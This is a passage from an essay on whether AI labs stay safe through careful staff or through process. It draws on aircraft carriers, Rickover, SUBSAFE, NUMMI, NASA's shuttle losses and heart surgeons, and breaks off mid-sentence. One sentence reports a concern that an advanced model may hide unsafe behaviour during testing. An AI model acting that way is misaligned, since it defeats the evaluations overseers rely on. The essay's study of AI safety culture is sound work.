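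Some who shared his fears stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Such a pattern could have at least three causes. Anthropic may have hired less concerned people as it grew, worried employees may stay longer and win promotion, or senior people may see more alarming evidence. Only the first would mean that Anthropic was finding fewer of the people premise 3 requires.

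### Should careful people join?

The usual case for joining an AI organisation is that the job will exist anyway. *Devil’s Advocate*, an essay answering a request that people stop advancing AI, argues that when thoughtful people stay out of a dangerous field, they slow or stop it only if it has too few capable people without them. Otherwise, the work continues with less thoughtful people doing it. The essay argues that AI already has enough capable people to keep going, so careful people should join the strongest teams and be "a voice of reason in the room".

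Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that even safety researchers do harm by joining a lab. Their methods make models easier to sell, and their presence makes the company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and lobby politicians. Managers can reassign the researchers to product work and dismiss them if they refuse. Ellen adds that working long hours with people on the same payroll is bad for anyone's judgment about safety.

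An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that working in a lab, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. Another participant argued that if a concerned person refuses a post, someone less skilled and less motivated by safety will take it, and the lab will look almost as responsible as before. He thought concerned people might do even more good outside the safety team, because colleagues can easily dismiss a safety researcher's fears as part of the job, but not an engineer's.

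Ellen objected that this treats each decision separately. One refusal may change nothing, but if a respected adviser stopped recommending the labs, a whole community might begin to see the work as unacceptable. Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join, because a lab staffed that way would at least find it harder to win trust.

The dispute depends largely on how replaceable the recruit is. Suppose the lab's second choice would do 95 per cent as much as the recruit to advance its models, but would be half as likely to report a danger. By taking the job, the recruit speeds the lab up very little and doubles the chance of a warning. If the second choice would do only 60 per cent as much, the recruit speeds up a possibly dangerous project far more, which makes Ellen's objection much stronger.

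A scarce researcher also has bargaining power. A company that dismisses someone for refusing an assignment loses time and probably has to hire someone less able, since it presumably hired the best candidate first. Labs that offer enormous sums for individual researchers evidently do not regard them as interchangeable. This scarcity undermines the claim that someone else would take the job anyway, but it also means that a researcher who does join can demand something in return, such as computing time for safety work or freedom to publish.

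People who defend joining an AI company cannot argue both that new employees add little to the danger because they are easily replaced and that they have much power to change the company. Employees who are hard to replace do have power, but they also contribute a lot to the technology, so joining makes sense for them only if they are willing to use that power. Few people may be willing to use it alone. OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back in 2023 by threatening to leave together, which shows how strong their position was but not that they would use it for safety.

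Staff can also act on their judgment by leaving. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the day after he published it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew further when the companies' chief executives called for a slowdown. Coxon could speak as an insider only because he had taken the jobs. But he could resign from Anthropic only once, and he no longer has any say in what it does. Kokotajlo thought that he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, and regretted only that he had not left sooner.

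### How to tell whether concern has fallen

To find out whether a lab's staff care less about safety than they used to, an outside body could ask all employees the same anonymous questions every year. Lists of resignations cannot show this because they leave out new recruits. The survey could ask employees how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they would delay a release over an unresolved danger, and whether they would say so to a manager. Anonymity matters because people who fear acting alone will not answer honestly if their employer can identify them.

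The survey would also need to follow individuals over time, using codes that the company could not trace. If each year's recruits were less concerned on arrival than the previous year's, the cause would be hiring or a change in who applied. If the people who left had been more concerned than those who stayed, departures would be part of the cause. If the same employees became less concerned as their shares grew in value, that would support Kokotajlo's view of incentives, though they might also have seen reassuring evidence. Surveying several labs at once would help distinguish a change at one company from a change in opinion everywhere.

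Staff surveys cannot reach people who refused job offers or who have left. Researchers could include them by collecting records of refused offers and interviewing leavers who are free to speak. They could also record who took over each leaver's work and how much computing time the successor received.

This approach measures the result instead of looking for a motive. Someone who suspects a lab of filtering out worried people can always suggest a subtler filter if the first turns out not to exist, but a stable share of worried recruits would be evidence against all such filters. A falling share would weaken premise 3, but would not by itself show that the lab had become more dangerous. Billsberry, Talbot and colleagues (2010), in *Book review of 'the people make the place'*, complained that after more than twenty years of research on Schneider's model there was still little data on whether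 having similar staff helps or harms an organisation.

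## What high-reliability organisations depend on

A high-reliability organisation runs dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. The best-known example is the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier, where a young, mostly inexperienced crew launches and lands jets at short intervals. In the 1980s, nearly all of the crew left within about 40 months, but the ships still had very few serious accidents. Their record suggests a lab might stay safe even if premise 3 fails and it cannot keep its careful people.

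### The Berkeley studies

In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did hazardous work every day but had few accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, they looked at nuclear power stations, electricity networks, air traffic control and aircraft carriers.

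Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* how they followed the aircraft carriers Enterprise and Carl Vinson, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. They learned how hard it was to arrange aircraft on the deck when one of them tried it on the crew's scale model. He created a jam that the crew of the real ship could have cleared only by pushing an aircraft overboard.

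Air traffic control and the electricity grid relied on careful selection, long training and stable teams. Aircraft carrier crews were much less stable. Half the officers changed every year, and after about 40 months almost the whole crew was new. A carrier also had to rebuild its working routines about every 18 months. If sailors left at a steady rate, roughly 45 per cent of the crew would be new each time.

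Performance still held up. A jet lands on a carrier by catching a cable with its hook. Before each landing, sailors must set each of four braking engines for the aircraft's weight. Too heavy a setting can tear out the hook, and too light a setting can let the jet roll off the deck into the sea. By April 1987 the Enterprise had completed 250,000 of these landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. That record gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of losses was below about three per million settings. Crews did not record mistakes that someone corrected in time, so the figure measures the reliability of the whole arrangement and is only weak evidence of how accurate each sailor was.

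The turnover figures are good evidence that carrier safety did not depend on particular individuals. But the Navy replaced each sailor with someone of much the same age, training and discipline, so turnover may not have changed the overall quality of the crew, and the figures are weak evidence about whether safety depended on it.

### Training, veterans and repeated checks

Rochlin and colleagues give three reasons why the ships' crews stayed skilled. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, had often served for many years and moved between similar ships. Many officers had already served on another carrier. And because newcomers arrived continually, someone aboard could nearly always teach them. A typical lieutenant commander was learning one job, training juniors and preparing for the next job at the same time.

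The researchers thought turnover even helped, because newcomers questioned old habits and people carried lessons from ship to ship. That is plausible, but they had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison. They also urged the Navy to keep its experienced people, especially the chiefs, so they did not think everyone aboard was replaceable.

A lab that doubles in size every year, as an employee said OpenAI had, always has at least half its staff in their first year. The proportion is about the same among a carrier's officers. But a carrier also had chiefs who had spent years doing the same job on similar ships, while no lab can hire someone with 20 years' experience of testing frontier models.

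Training time mattered too. The Navy once cut a carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. Rochlin and colleagues reported that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. Their evidence was their own observation of one ship, but the Navy had changed the training without changing how it chose the crew.

The Navy also had many people check the same thing. As many as a dozen might be listening when sailors set the braking engines. Suppose each checker misses 1 wrong setting in 100. If three checkers err independently, all three will miss only 1 in a million. But if all three rely on the same wrong figure for the aircraft's weight in 1 case in 1,000, they will all miss about 1 in 1,000, and a fourth checker will hardly help. The Navy reduced this danger by putting the engine teams in separate compartments, so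 a shared error could come only from the control tower, which had its own cross-checks. Three reviewers at a lab who all read the same summary of a model's test results would be much less independent.

### Five principles

The organisational theorist Karl Weick and colleagues proposed five hallmarks of high-reliability organisations in 1999, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) recount in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later developed them into a widely used set of principles. The table matches each hallmark with a US Navy practice. Most of the practices come from aircraft carriers, but the first comes from *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress about submarine safety.

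| Principle | Practice | What individuals must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | In yearly training, submarine staff hear a recording of a hull collapsing | Which small faults could become fatal |
| Reluctance to simplify | Officers from many units argue over the next day's flights | Whether another unit's demand is unsafe |
| Sensitivity to operations | Sailors on several radio and telephone channels listen to each landing | Whether something sounds wrong |
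| Commitment to resilience | Officers learn other people's jobs so that they can take over | What to do when the usual routine fails |
| Deference to expertise | The lowest-ranking sailor on deck may halt flights without asking | Whether the danger is serious enough |

Each practice is a procedure that gives individual judgment more weight. A sailor who sees a loose tool on the deck has both the right and the duty to stop flights. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor who was wrong, and they often congratulate one who was right. The rule removes much of the fear of acting alone that can keep employees silent. But it only works if somebody notices the tool, so it is pointless to ask how much of the safety came from the rule and how much from the sailor.

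Kroll and colleagues argue that a concern can change the outcome only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such concerns as decisive, so that people do not have to argue the point again each time. They also cite experiments in which having someone play devil's advocate on a team had little effect when the disagreement was insincere or colleagues saw it as a formality. A lab could therefore appoint an official critic and gain little from it.

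Leveson and colleagues point out that junior crew on an aircraft carrier may stop a landing but may not order one. Stopping is nearly always safe there because a carrier at sea has little other traffic around it. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The carrier's rule should suit AI labs wherever stopping is also the safe choice, as it usually is during a test. Letting any employee switch off a model that a hospital was relying on would be riskier.

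Deference to expertise also assumes that the people closest to the work are right. Leveson and colleagues note that operators have prevented some accidents and caused others by ignoring procedures, and that people can usually tell the difference only in hindsight.

### Rickover's interviews

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, made the strongest case for the importance of personnel. He selected the programme's engineers and officers himself. In his speech *Engineering Opportunities* (1953), he said that he had interviewed about 1,000 engineers in 15 years. He also said, "If one chooses the right people, there is little else to do," which is close to the strong claim.

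Rickover (1954), in *Administering A Large Military Development Project*, called recruiting competent people "the single most important responsibility". He had interviewed more than 14,000 recent graduates by the time he wrote his essay "Doing a Job", according to the extract in *Admiral Rickover on the Perils of Managment*. In that essay he wrote that "people, not organizations or management systems, get things done", and that managers should therefore give subordinates authority early in their careers.

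Rickover also thought that organisations could not do complex jobs effectively "with transients" (*rickover on modern management from 1982*, 2015). He feared that people who saw a job as a stepping stone would neglect the organisation's long-term interests. Transients ran the carriers very well, which seems to contradict him, but the Navy could divide a landing into small tasks and teach each one through constant practice. An engineer, by contrast, may need years to understand a reactor design. Much of the work in an AI lab is probably closer to designing a reactor, so Rickover's warning may apply to labs better than the carriers' record does.

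The programme earned a strong reputation for safety. *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* records that after NASA lost the shuttle Columbia, a congressional committee invited Rickover's successor Frank Bowman to explain the programme's safety culture. But Rickover's choice of people was only one part of the programme. *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman* (2000) describes a centrally managed organisation with a single purpose and total responsibility for naval reactors, whose director had direct access to the Secretaries of the Navy and Energy. Few company safety teams have comparable authority.

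Nobody has run a nuclear navy with the same rules and ordinary recruits, so we cannot tell from the record how much the interviews contributed. Rickover was also judging his own method. The qualities he praised were technical knowledge and a sense of responsibility for the work, so his success is weak evidence about hiring people for their concern about harm.

### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but Sullivan told Congress that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

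Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the work did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent were below standard. At that rate, the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. Thresher's officers had presumably passed Rickover's selection, but even excellent officers could do little about a bad joint once the submarine was deep under water.

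The Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, less than two months later. Its narrow purpose is to keep water out of the submarine and make sure the submarine can recover from flooding. Workers must record and sign for each relevant job, and independent reviewers then check the records. Without this evidence the Navy will not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. SUBSAFE therefore requires evidence even from the kind of carefully chosen people Rickover relied on.

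SUBSAFE also divides authority among three offices. Programme managers control cost and schedule, technical experts set the standards and approve any exceptions, and a safety office carries out audits. A manager who is running late cannot waive a requirement without the experts' approval. The experts still use their judgment, and the official who certifies a submarine must first confirm that any disagreements have been discussed and resolved.

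Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. It has never lost a submarine that SUBSAFE had certified, and NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme, reports that this is still true. Kroll and colleagues count the Scorpion, which sank in 1968, as a submarine covered by the programme. Sullivan, whose office had final authority over SUBSAFE's technical requirements, testified that it was not certified. Even with the Scorpion included, the record up to 2003 is hard to explain as luck. If losses had continued at the old rate from 1963 to 2003, the chance of losing at most one submarine would have been roughly 1 in 40,000. SUBSAFE may not explain all of the improvement, because the Navy's submarines changed greatly after 1915.

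The programme also needed people to take it seriously. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found that past success had made staff complacent and that people were starting to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. Vaughan describes a similar drift at NASA before the Challenger disaster, but the Navy's auditors noticed the drift in their programme before a certified submarine was lost. So a procedure can weaken when the people using it stop caring, and an independent audit can reveal this.

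### Accidents that no crew could prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some technologies would have accidents whoever ran them. He developed this idea, normal accident theory, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He was concerned with systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see, with tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Adding backup devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex.

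At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, and the operators could not tell what was happening inside the reactor. Barkett and colleagues add that staff had improvised workarounds for minor faults for years, and that these had gradually become normal practice. They present this as a complement to Perrow's theory, but it also weakens his conclusion that such accidents are inevitable. If the workarounds made the accident possible, a more disciplined plant might have avoided it.

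Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow's categories do not match accident records. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident and airliners seldom crash. He put manufacturing in a safer category, although many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by its accident rate, which would make the theory circular.

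The political scientist Scott Sagan defended Perrow's pessimism with a long list of near misses in the handling of nuclear weapons. Leveson and colleagues admire the research but point out that the near misses could mean either that the world was lucky or that the safeguards were strong enough to stop every mistake from becoming a catastrophe.

As with the shuttle's early flights, a clean record could reflect either good safeguards or luck. If there were 50 near misses and each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in an explosion, there would still be about a 61 per cent chance of no explosion at all. It is more informative to look at what prevented an explosion each time, because a lock that worked as designed is evidence of a good safeguard and a bomb that happened to land in soft mud is not.

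If Perrow is right about AI, the strong claim is false, because even excellent staff would eventually have a serious accident. The weak claim could still be true, because careful staff might make accidents rarer.

### Were the Berkeley cases special?

The Berkeley group chose to study organisations because they had good records. Leveson and colleagues point out that studying only these organisations cannot show that the practices the group found caused the good records. Less successful organisations may have had the same practices.

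The group also studied only parts of organisations. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that flight operations are just one of a carrier's many tasks, and that the units studied did not necessarily represent the whole. Despite its excellent landing record, the Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues suspected that an unusually difficult exercise was partly responsible. Similarly, a lab might test its models for dangerous abilities very well but guard their weights badly.

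Leveson and colleagues also doubt that these systems were complex or tightly coupled. If they were not, their success does not refute Perrow. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. Rochlin and colleagues agreed about air traffic control, but thought carriers worked close to the limit of what was possible. Either way, engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system. An AI lab can loosen the coupling too, for example by testing its agents on computers with no internet connection.

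Leveson and colleagues' most serious objection is that reliable parts can make an unsafe whole. In 1999, as the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft was descending, its legs unfolded and briefly jolted a sensor. The software's engineers had been told that the sensor's signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines. The craft crashed although the legs, the sensor and the software had all worked as specified. Similarly, every team at a lab could do its job carefully and correctly, and the lab could still release a dangerous system because nobody had examined how the teams' work fitted together.

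### Conditions that AI labs lack

La Porte described people in high-reliability organisations as knowing almost everything technical about what they were doing. They could learn this much because the technology changed slowly. Leveson and colleagues count only a few major changes in nearly 75 years of carrier aviation, and say that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years. Frontier labs replace their models within months and cannot fully explain how any of them works. Veterans on a carrier could teach new people the job, which is harder at a lab, where the job itself may be new.

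Carrier crews also agreed on what counted as failure, because failures such as losing an aircraft at sea were obvious. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that AI alignment research lacks well-defined failure modes, a long record of how often failures happen, and assurance that the systems will keep behaving as they did before. Two careful employees could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model had deceived anyone.

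The missing record matters because claims of extreme safety need a great deal of experience to support them. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Confirming that from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. A lab running a million copies of a model could reach three billion hours in 125 days, but those hours would count only if the copies failed independently, people kept using them in the same way, and someone noticed every failure. Navaie adds that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing, a difficulty that engineers in other fields largely avoid.

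Independent checking is also less developed in AI than in SUBSAFE, which requires independent review before a submarine goes to sea. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an outside replication, audit or attack test of its main claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Only one person judged the papers, and published papers may not reflect the checks inside labs.

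Labs also have more reason to put output before safety. In peacetime an aircraft carrier can cancel flights in bad weather and lose little, because the flights are mainly for training. A company that delays a product may lose customers to a rival. SUBSAFE was the only clear case Leveson and colleagues found of an organisation that always put safety first, and it had a narrow task and no competitors. NASA managers said safety came first, but before the Columbia disaster shuttle staff received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline.

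The conflict between speed and safety may be smaller than managers think. Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's plans to return to the Moon and found that pressure to work faster shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because rushed work had to be redone. In the simulation, that pressure also made the design much less safe, while early attention to safety saved time and money. This is only weak evidence about AI labs, because they can sell a model long before they have found its faults.

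Some recent work applies high-reliability principles to AI agents instead of the companies that make them. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes organising agents according to these principles. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats agreement between several AI outputs as a form of deference to expertise. Checking for agreement may reduce random errors, but copies of one model can share a mistake.

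*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors look beyond written policies and judge whether an AI company's staff search for hidden faults before they cause an incident. Auditors could use a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" cultures, in which people deny problems and blame individuals, to "generative" ones, in which people look for trouble. They could also ask a lab how often its junior staff halted a test in the past year, and what happened to those staff afterwards.

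## Same people under a new system, new people under an old one

One direct way to separate the effects of staff and process would be to change one and keep the other. Nobody has tried this with an AI lab, but events elsewhere have come close. A failed car factory reopened under new management with many of its old workers. NASA lost a second shuttle 17 years after the first, under different leaders. Heart surgeons each operated at several hospitals during the same months. Studies of financial advisers and police officers add evidence about how colleagues influence each other and whether dismissing people helps. None of these was a true experiment, because something else always changed.

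### The car plant that reopened

General Motors closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. The plant's productivity and quality were among the worst in the company, absenteeism was about 25 per cent, and more than 700 grievances were unresolved. In 1984 it reopened as New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture with Toyota, which ran the factory. Adler (1992) studied the plant for *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, mainly by interviewing managers, workers and union officials. About 85 per cent of the 2,200 hourly workers NUMMI hired over 20 months came from the old plant, including all the union's leaders.

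NUMMI closely copied Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. Teams worked out the best sequence of movements for each job, and everyone who did that job had to follow it exactly until the team agreed on an improvement. The old plant had employed 82 industrial engineers to set these methods, and NUMMI employed none. A worker who noticed a fault could pull a cord to call the team leader, and the line stopped if they couldn't solve the problem within 60 seconds. NUMMI also promised to avoid layoffs unless its survival was at stake. When sales fell in 1987 and 1988, it sent surplus workers on training courses instead of laying them off.

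The table compares the old plant in 1978 with NUMMI in its first years and with Takaoka. Adler reproduces the figures from an analysis by Krafcik, a former quality engineer at NUMMI. A higher reliability score is better.

| Measure | GM Fremont | NUMMI | Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per car | 43.1 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Hours per car, adjusted for the car and equipment | 29.1 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
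| *Consumer Reports* reliability score | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |

Hours per car fell by 52 per cent, or by 33 per cent after the adjustment, so part of the improvement came from making a different car with fewer welds and options. Toyota had also designed the car and already knew how to build it. A cut of a third is still very large for a workforce that managers had considered hopeless. Absenteeism also fell, to about 2.5 per cent.

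The workforce was less stable than the figure of 85 per cent suggests. General Motors had laid off 5,700 people when the plant closed, and only a third of them, about 1,870, were among NUMMI's first 2,200 hourly workers. Applicants also had to pass three days of tests and interviews, so NUMMI may simply have picked the best third.

Adler gives good reasons to doubt it. About 2,500 of the former workers never applied, and he thinks they had probably found better alternatives than those who applied. Most applicants who failed in the early rounds got jobs later. A company representative said the workers NUMMI never rehired had very poor records, such as assaults on colleagues. The union, which took part in the selection, formally disputed only four decisions.

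Fear is a more plausible rival explanation. Two-fifths of the workers who lost their jobs were still unemployed at the end of 1983, and those who found work in other industries took pay cuts averaging about 40 per cent. Some workers told Adler they still thought about closure every day. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, agreed that losing their jobs had made people more receptive. But he pointed out that many plants had closed and laid people off without improving in this way, and he believed the workers would have gone back to their old ways under the old management. NUMMI's results had also lasted seven years by the time Adler wrote.

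NUMMI changed its managers too, which is its largest weakness as evidence about staff judgment. Toyota sent 30 to 35 managers and coordinators. General Motors chose another 16 managers, and interviewers looked for honesty, humility and the ability to listen in them. NUMMI is good evidence that the same workers can perform much better under different managers using a different system, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the managers and how much from the system. Someone who believes in careful hiring could say that Toyota hired carefully where it mattered most.

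### Injuries at NUMMI

NUMMI's safety record was much less impressive than its cars. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) used files from California's workplace safety agency to compare the plant's injuries with those at other car plants. For most of the period from 1988 to 1992, NUMMI recorded between 30 and 45 injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 workers, with no sign of improvement. Car plants of its size averaged 35.2 in 1992, and the best quarter of them averaged 24.2.

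NUMMI probably recorded its injuries more completely than most plants, which would make it look less safe than it was. But workers also told Adler and colleagues that they delayed reporting pain because coworkers or managers might think they were shirking, which would make the plant look safer. The figures therefore show, at most, that NUMMI was not clearly safer than ordinary car plants.

The plant had nine safety staff for 3,700 workers, or 2.4 per thousand, while Toyota's plant in Kentucky had about 4 per thousand. None of the nine had more than a few weeks of formal training in ergonomics, the fitting of work to the human body. A member of the safety department said that the people responsible for safety on the shop floor put their effort into quality and productivity because senior managers had pressed them about those.

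The weakness became obvious when the plant switched to a new model in August 1992. Many parts did not fit, and workers had to push and wrench them into place. Managers had also suspended job rotation, which would have rested tired muscles, because workers had not yet learned their second jobs. In the month after production began, 12 per cent more workers missed work because of job-related injuries or illnesses than a year earlier. The state agency cited NUMMI for two serious violations in January 1993.

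NUMMI then planned the 1995 launch of a new truck differently. It trained the planning team in ergonomics, worked more closely with suppliers and rotated workers between at least two jobs from the first vehicle onwards. In the first three months, reported injuries in the truck area were nearly 30 per cent lower than in the previous year. The line reached full output in 48 days, compared with 77 for the earlier model, so the extra attention to safety did not slow the launch.

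Process explains much of this improvement, but not necessarily all of it. Only two of the 34 people who planned the 1992 changeover had been through a major model change, whereas for the truck NUMMI picked people who had worked on at least one. One successful launch did not solve the problem either, as the plant fell behind its wider target of cutting injuries by 30 per cent.

NUMMI's managers had built a system for finding defects in cars but had given far less attention to strained wrists and backs. Like BP's refineries and the carrier Enterprise, the plant was much better at preventing one kind of failure than another, and the same workers there were involved in both.

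### NASA after Challenger

NASA between its two shuttle disasters is closer to the reverse case, in which the people changed and the system mostly stayed the same. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. Foam from the external fuel tank had struck its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Chapter 8 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the similarities to the Challenger disaster. NASA's top administrators, Congress and the White House had all changed in the 17 years between the accidents, but the agency still depended on politicians who accepted ambitious plans and then restricted the money for them.

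The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit it, just as they had not expected damage to the O-rings that failed on Challenger. In both cases, engineers decided after the first incidents that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. Foam came off one part of the tank on about 10 per cent of the flights with usable pictures. In October 2002 a large piece damaged a fitting on one of the boosters. Managers set a deadline for dealing with the problem, then moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight.

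While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which was hard to do without the pictures. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to the night before the Challenger launch. Nobody thought to invite safety staff to the Challenger discussion. Safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia, but the Board found that they "simply listened and concurred".

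NASA made many of the changes that investigators recommended after Challenger, but managers later undid them. The agency cut its safety staff to save money, and in at least one case the same person held three safety posts. The Board concluded that NASA could not solve its problems "simply by retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel". It added in an endnote that replacing people after an accident suggests they caused it and gives a false impression that the problem has gone away. The Board also held that individuals must always take responsibility for their actions. Its conclusion does not settle whether better people would have helped alongside better organisation.

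The case has defects as a natural experiment. The Board's chapter describes turnover among leaders but does not count how many of the shuttle's engineers and middle managers had left since 1986. If many of them had stayed, the similar decisions would be less surprising. The system also changed, because NASA reformed it and then reversed some of the reforms.

The Board's support for Vaughan's theory is also not independent evidence for it, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter herself, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. Her earlier prediction of another accident is fairly weak evidence for her explanation, since NASA would probably have lost another shuttle eventually whatever the cause.

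The accident record cannot show whether NASA became safer between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th shuttle flight, then flew 87 missions safely before losing Columbia on the next. The loss rate fell from one in 25 flights to one in 88, but if the risk had been the overall rate of 2 in 113 on every flight, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been about 21 per cent.

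A wider NASA study (2019) covered accidents in several spaceflight programmes, including commercial suborbital ones. The nine most frequent problems it lists include poor control of technical risks, incomplete procedures, inadequate inspection and failure to learn from earlier incidents. None of the nine is a fault in anyone's character. The list is useful for deciding what to check, but investigators who look for organisational problems tend to find them. The frequency of a problem also doesn't show how many accidents fixing it would have prevented.

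Individuals did matter in the decisions about Columbia. One engineer, an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, used his contacts to persuade managers that the foam was no threat. Colleagues accepted his word without question, although he lacked the expertise to judge damage to the different material on the edge of the wing. Someone more aware of the limits of his knowledge might have said he didn't know. Staff at the Kennedy Space Center had asked the Defense Department for pictures of the shuttle without going through the usual channels, and managers cancelled the request. So some people at NASA judged the danger better than others, but their influence on the decisions depended on their rank and reputation.

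### Heart surgeons at several hospitals

People usually work for different employers at different times, so comparing a person's work at two employers mixes the effect of experience with the effect of changing employer. Heart surgeons in Pennsylvania allow a comparison without this problem, because many operated at more than one hospital during the same period. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) uses them to test how much of a skilled worker's performance carries over from one employer to another. An earlier version, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003), gives the method and figures in detail.

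The study covers all of the more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations performed in the state in 1994 and 1995, by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average three-month period, about 30 per cent of the surgeons worked at two or more hospitals. The surgeon leads the operating team, but the nurses, technicians and anaesthetist usually work for one hospital, so a surgeon who moves between hospitals usually works with a different team at each.

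Surgeons who operate more often tend to lose fewer patients. Huckman and Pisano asked whether it matters where surgeons get that practice. After allowing for age, illnesses and other risks, they estimated how a patient's chance of dying in hospital varied with how many operations the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, counting those at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere.

About 18 more operations at the same hospital, a typical difference between surgeons, was associated with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in a patient's chance of death, or about 19 per cent of the average predicted chance of 1.8 per cent. Operations at other hospitals made almost no difference. This suggests that the skill surgeons gain from practice does not fully carry over from one hospital to another.

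One of the surgeons lost 1 of 143 patients (0.7 per cent) at one hospital and 5 of 74 (6.8 per cent) at another. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, the second rate was still about five times the first. Huckman and Pisano chose this example because the contrast was so sharp, and with so few deaths, luck may account for much of it.

The overall pattern has two likely explanations. Surgeons may work better with colleagues and equipment they know well. They may also get the best nurses and anaesthetists at hospitals where they bring in a lot of business. When Huckman and Pisano allowed for each surgeon's share of the hospital's operations, the benefit of local practice fell to 0.26 points, and the difference between practice at the same hospital and practice elsewhere was no longer statistically significant. According to a summary by Healthcare Economist (2009), the published article treats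 familiarity as the likelier cause but calls the evidence for it preliminary.

The main weakness is that nobody assigned surgeons or patients to hospitals at random. Other doctors may send more patients to a surgeon at the hospital where that surgeon does well, so good results could cause the higher number of operations. Using the previous quarter's operations reduces this problem but does not remove it if a surgeon is consistently better at one hospital. Patients may also differ in ways the records don't show.

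The practical effect was also modest. Huckman and Pisano estimated that if every surgeon who split their work between hospitals had moved all of it to one main hospital, Pennsylvania would have had about 12 fewer deaths a year, a 2 per cent reduction from 598. More than 1,400 patients a year would have had to go to a different hospital.

In the main comparisons, surgeons whose patients died more often in one quarter tended to have worse results in the next, while the hospital's earlier death rate did not predict those results. But the link with the surgeon's past record disappeared when Huckman and Pisano allowed for lasting differences between hospitals, so this evidence that surgeons themselves differ in quality is fragile.

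Later figures from PHC4, the state agency that collects the data, suggest that a hospital's experience may matter less than one would expect. Fourteen hospitals that had started doing bypass operations after 1995 had results in 2000 that did not differ significantly from those of more experienced hospitals. Perhaps experienced surgeons brought their skill with them, though these hospitals may also have hired whole teams who knew the work.

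### New colleagues and bad apples

A careful person may become less careful among careless colleagues. This is hard to study because people choose where to work, and dishonest people may choose to work together. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, avoided this problem by studying mergers between American financial advisory firms, because a merger gives advisers new colleagues they did not choose.

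Mergers also change a firm's owners and policies, so Dimmock and colleagues compared advisers at different branches of the same merging firm. Advisers whose new coworkers had a history of misconduct were about 37 per cent more likely to commit misconduct themselves than those whose new coworkers had none. The effect was stronger between coworkers of similar backgrounds.

If each case of misconduct led directly to 0.37 more, and each of those led to another 0.37, the total would be

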